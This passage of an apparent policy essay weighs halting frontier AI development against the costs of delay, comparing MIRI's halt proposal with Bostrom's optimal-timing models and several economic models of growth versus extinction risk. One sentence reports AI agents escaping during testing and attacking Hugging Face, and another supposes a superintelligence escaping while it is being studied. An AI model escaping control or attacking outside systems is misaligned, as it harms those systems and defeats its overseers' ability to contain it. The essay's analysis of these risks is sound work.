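A pause might not meet that condition. METR detected the acceleration at Anthropic by studying models that were still improving, and a pause would stop that improvement. Researchers might learn more about takeoff if development continued while governments built an off switch. If the switch subtracts half a point, it's worth building when people have more than a 12.5% chance of recognizing a fast takeoff in time to use it.

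MIRI also wants to keep options open. Scher and colleagues say governments should prepare for a long halt because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Governments could then shorten the halt if the problem proved easier. The paper advises leaders to weigh the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths. This advice is sensible but hard to reconcile with the claim that a 10% risk is unacceptable whatever the alternative.

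A long halt is also less reversible than it looks. Governments can make frontier training legal again in a day, but they can't undo deaths from delayed treatments or easily take back the powers they gave to inspectors. Most of this damage would be small after two years but might not be after 30.

A halt might become permanent. Suppose a halt has a 5% chance of never ending, and giving up superintelligence forever would forfeit half of what is at stake. The expected loss is then 2.5% of what is at stake, almost half of what the halt in the original example is worth. A firm expiry date would reduce this danger, but it would also force governments to decide again, possibly before they are ready.

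### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Some arguments for a halt would hold even if a fast takeoff were extremely unlikely. Suppose the probability of a fast takeoff, f, is one in a million, and a halt would lower the risk of human extinction by 30 percentage points if takeoff is fast. In a population of eight billion, the halt would save 2,400 lives on average, which seems like a strong case for it. Counting future generations makes the number far larger.

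The same reasoning also works against a halt. If a halt raises the risk of extinction by one in a million when takeoff is slow, the expected loss is about 8,000 lives. Counting a trillion future people multiplies both figures by the same factor, so the halt remains just as bad a choice. Nobody can estimate either probability to within one in a million, so an argument that depends on chances this small can support almost any policy.

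Very large stakes reduce the importance of ordinary losses. For someone who cares equally about everyone who might live over the next million years, ten years of lost economic growth is a tiny share of what is at stake. The decision then depends almost entirely on whether a halt raises or lowers the risk of a permanent catastrophe. In the original example, a halt lowers that risk whenever f is above 3.2%.

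Gardiner's requirement that a threat be credible is one way to keep tiny probabilities from dominating a decision. Sunstein points out that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves judging its probability, but the requirement is still useful. The danger from AI easily meets it, since many researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, while a one in a million chance that a particular home computer will be used to build superintelligence probably doesn't.

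MIRI's researchers would accept some additional risk of extinction to protect other things people value. They would rather not monitor home computers, and they would let the world keep its AI chips.

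## How long to wait: lives now against the risk of extinction

A long halt could also lead to more deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases and aging that a superintelligence under human control might learn to cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking to get those cures sooner. He often favors moving quickly, which shocked some of his admirers because he was one of the philosophers who made extinction from AI a serious research subject.

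Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. An impersonal view also counts the people who will exist only if humanity survives. He says he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one, but he thinks it may be part of a more plausible ethics and is worth working through by itself.

### Forty years or 1,400

Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it goes well. People would live about 1,400 years if they kept the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, roughly 0.07% a year. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching now lengthens the average life when

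(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even risk is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 1,400, the break-even risk would be 33%.

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with heart disease who is considering dangerous surgery. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, because the disease will eventually kill the patient. But a patient can also wait for a better surgeon, so he next asks how long to delay if safety research lowers the risk each year. For a delay of t years, the average person can expect to live

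40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − remaining risk) × 1,400

years. The first part is the life people get while they wait. In the second part, e^(−t/40) is the share of them still alive at the launch.

People should stop waiting when another year of research would save fewer lives than would be lost to ordinary causes in that time. If each year of research cuts the risk of extinction by a tenth, that point comes when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, which roughly equals the 2% of people who would die that year and would otherwise have gained a very long life.

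The table gives the best delay for different starting risks and rates of safety progress. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| What the model includes | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 95% risk, falling 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None | 31.4 years |
| People care 3% less about each later year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 92.9 years |
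| Life after success is twice as good | None | 6.7 years | None | 44.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 46.3 years |

This table corrects a figure in Bostrom's from 14.3 years to 31.4. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* spotted the error, and the formula confirms the correction.

Very fast safety progress shortens the best delay, because the work is soon done. If a 50% risk falls by 90% a year, the best delay is 1.7 years. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting reduces the risk so little. The best delay is longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow but still useful.

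Even with all three changes, people in the model launch at a high level of risk. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, they launch after 8.4 years, when it is still 20.6%, about twice the level that Scher and colleagues call unacceptable.

The model's death rate is also too high for a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whereas 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, about 4% of people would die during a five-year halt and miss the chance of a longer life, compared with 12% in the model. Substituting 0.8% lengthens the 9.4-year delay to about 19 years. That is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best delay is probably still a good deal longer than in Bostrom's table.

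### Hurry, then pause

Bostrom thinks safety research will advance fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. In one of his examples, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

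If such a system starts with a 50% risk, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts the risk to 26%. At a starting risk of 80%, the best pause is 6.3 years. If the system is still five years away and safety research is slow in the meantime, people facing a 50% starting risk would do best to get the system immediately, if they could, and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom describes this approach of moving quickly and then pausing as "swift to harbor, slow to berth."

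Safety tests help because developers can launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In his example, when developers don't know how dangerous their system is, regular tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 years to about five and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

This advice depends on the finished system being safe to study. If a superintelligence could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, much of the danger would come during the pause meant to reduce it. Because leads are only a few months, even a 1.3-year pause would probably also require an agreement with rivals.

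That agreement could be much narrower than MIRI's. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period when dangerous systems are close to being built, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest data centers are idle.

### How a pause can do harm

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some are familiar objections to a halt, such as overhang, secret projects and lost trust. Others involve bad design. A badly designed pause might burden useful products with paperwork while missing the real dangers. An exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to armed forces, with less public oversight and more interest in weapons. A recession could also make people see the world as a fight over limited resources.

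The risks of a pause depend on who imposes it. A leading developer can use its lead to take precautions without new government powers, and its pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer than it should, especially if it grows out of a political movement against superintelligence itself. A worldwide ban with good verification might avoid a shift to military projects, but it is the most likely to become permanent because development can't continue anywhere else.

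A ban could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom imagines decision-makers who are never very old or sick, so they always have personal reasons to wait a few more decades. After those decades, other people are in charge, and they have their own reasons to wait.

He doesn't recommend a particular policy. He lists possible harms without giving their probabilities, and most of them apply much more strongly to a badly designed pause than to the one MIRI has drafted. The exception is the danger that a pause becomes permanent, since MIRI's halt would have no fixed end date.

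### The certain death of 97%

In a footnote, Bostrom says the risk of catastrophe can also be read as the share of humanity expected to die. The commenter who spotted the error in his table used this to restate the simple case. If a 97% chance that everyone dies is worth taking, so is a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The commenter thinks the original gamble is even worse, because under the plan the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

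Bostrom replies that the simple case identifies only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading. He adds that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected death toll is the same. A lottery also leaves some people with centuries of life and others with nothing, which matters to anyone who values equal outcomes.

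These distinctions are fair, but the difficulty remains. Risks of around 20% are still acceptable in Bostrom's fuller models, so the commenter can ask the same question about killing a fifth of humanity. The lottery is horrible, but someone who objects to extinction should prefer it to the gamble, though someone who objects mainly to the killing may find the gamble easier to tolerate.

### People who don't exist yet

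Bostrom's critics most often object that he leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argues that Bostrom can't escape responsibility by saying he is only exploring one view, since he chose to publish this analysis and postpone the one that counts future people. Häggström also thinks most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% risk of extinction, though he cites no survey.

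Even a small concern for later generations changes the results a lot. The commenter who made the 97% comparison also calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy for those generations. If the risk started at 20% and fell 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. If they were willing to give up half, they would wait at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

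The next table starts from a 50% risk and compares the two ethical views. Its figures for humanity's chance of survival include an assumed 0.1% annual risk of extinction from other catastrophes, which lasts until a successful launch removes it.

| Length of halt | Average years left for people alive today, risk falling 10% a year | Chance that humanity survives, risk falling 10% a year | Average years left for people alive today, risk falling 1% a year | Chance that humanity survives, risk falling 1% a year |
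|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | 50% | 700 | 50% |
| 5 years | 875 | 70% | 653 | 52% |
| 30 years | 668 | 95% | 438 | 61% |

If safety research goes well, a five-year halt is better than none on both the view that counts only people alive today and the impersonal view, which values humanity's survival. A 30-year halt is slightly worse than none for people alive today but much better for humanity's survival, and the best delay on the impersonal view is about 38 years. If safety research goes badly, the first view favors launching at once, while the impersonal view still favors waiting.

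In the comments, Bostrom defends his narrower focus by pointing out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now. One critic answers that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile but still lived happily. Both can be right, since people can care much less about each future person than about their own parents and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end.

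Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The need for consent is a strong reason not to leave the decision to a company, but a long halt also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it. According to Bostrom, people who are old, sick or poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and some of them might choose the gamble.

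### Would success bring such long lives?

The figure of 1,400 years assumes that superintelligence cures aging and that everyone gets the cure. Bostrom admits he picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, but he thinks it is conservative. If success brought only 60 years, the best delay, given a 50% risk that falls 10% a year, would rise from 9.4 years to about 19.5.

Several commenters doubt that ordinary people would get the treatment. If a tenth of the population lived 1,400 years and everyone else lived 40, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If only a few thousand billionaires benefited, almost no risk would be worth taking for the average person. Bostrom's calculations include no outcome worse than death, but another commenter fears one in which a powerful few use obedient AI to keep everyone else in servitude.

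Other research might also lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment, expected within five years, that would slow age-related decline by 90%. Waiting 50 years for safer AI would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, which one commenter considers a serious omission. How much this possibility helps the case for a halt depends largely on whether the exemption for specialized medical AI would let researchers keep working toward such a treatment.

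### Growth against extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about income. In Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones of Stanford University supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but might end humanity in any year of use. People should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth

He measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. For the United States he puts it at about six, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. AI is therefore not worth using if the yearly risk is above 10% divided by six, or about 1.7%.

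In Jones's model, as people get richer, extra income matters less to them and they value life more, so eventually they should stop using AI. Suppose AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, people should use AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income fades faster, as in another standard case Jones considers, they should stop after four and a half years, with incomes up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. The one major exception he finds is AI that greatly reduces deaths, which could justify much larger risks because longer lives don't lose their value as quickly as extra income.

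In this model, a halt that doesn't make AI safer only postpones the same choice. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 2% a year, too high to use AI, and falls by a tenth during each year of a halt. After five years it would be about 1.2%. In the cautious case, ignoring ordinary growth during the halt, people should use AI for about three years after a five-year halt, at a total risk of 3.5%, and for about 28 years after a 30-year halt, at a total risk of 2.4%. The longer halt allows far more growth at slightly less risk, but people wait 25 years longer for it. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses, and his corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases.

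Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman give a different reason to wait. As Jones summarizes their 2023 work, it can be best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if some of the costs are irreversible. The basic logic is that waiting pays when

chance of harm × irreversible damage × chance of learning in time > benefits lost by waiting

For example, suppose AI has a 20% chance of doing irreversible damage equal to 100 years of its benefits. A five-year halt is worthwhile if it has more than a 25% chance of revealing the danger in time. A 30-year halt isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to reveal the danger, because people give up 30 years of benefits to avoid an expected loss of 20. If the damage were ten times greater, the longer halt would be worthwhile with more than a 15% chance of revealing the danger in time. The same logic supports adopting AI gradually, beginning with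 uses that are easy to reverse.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, challenge the assumption that going slower is safer. The second author is the same Leopold Aschenbrenner who argued for a comfortable American lead in *Situational Awareness*. In their basic model, each level of technology carries some yearly risk of catastrophe, and

total risk = the sum over all levels of (yearly risk at that level × years spent there)

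Faster growth shortens the time people spend at each dangerous level of technology. Stopping forever at a level with any constant yearly risk makes catastrophe eventually certain. At 0.1% a year, for instance, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is about 63%. Growth can also make people safer because richer societies are willing to spend more on safety, so the yearly risk may rise at first and fall later.

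In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, humanity has about a 65% chance of long-term survival, and jumping ten years ahead raises it by about 0.7 percentage points. Freezing all technology at the example's current risk of 0.1% a year would lower the chance of survival by about 0.3 points after five years and 1.9 points after 30. These losses are small if a halt removes even a few percentage points of risk from superintelligence.

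A halt on frontier AI also wouldn't freeze all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result applies when everything that affects risk speeds up equally, and they note that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may work better than changing the pace of all research. They also consider dangers that come from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. If each new technology is a single dangerous experiment, going faster only makes the danger arrive sooner, while stopping before the experiment avoids it. MIRI describes superintelligence as an experiment of this kind. Delaying it by five or 30 years lowers the risk only if researchers use the time to make it safer.
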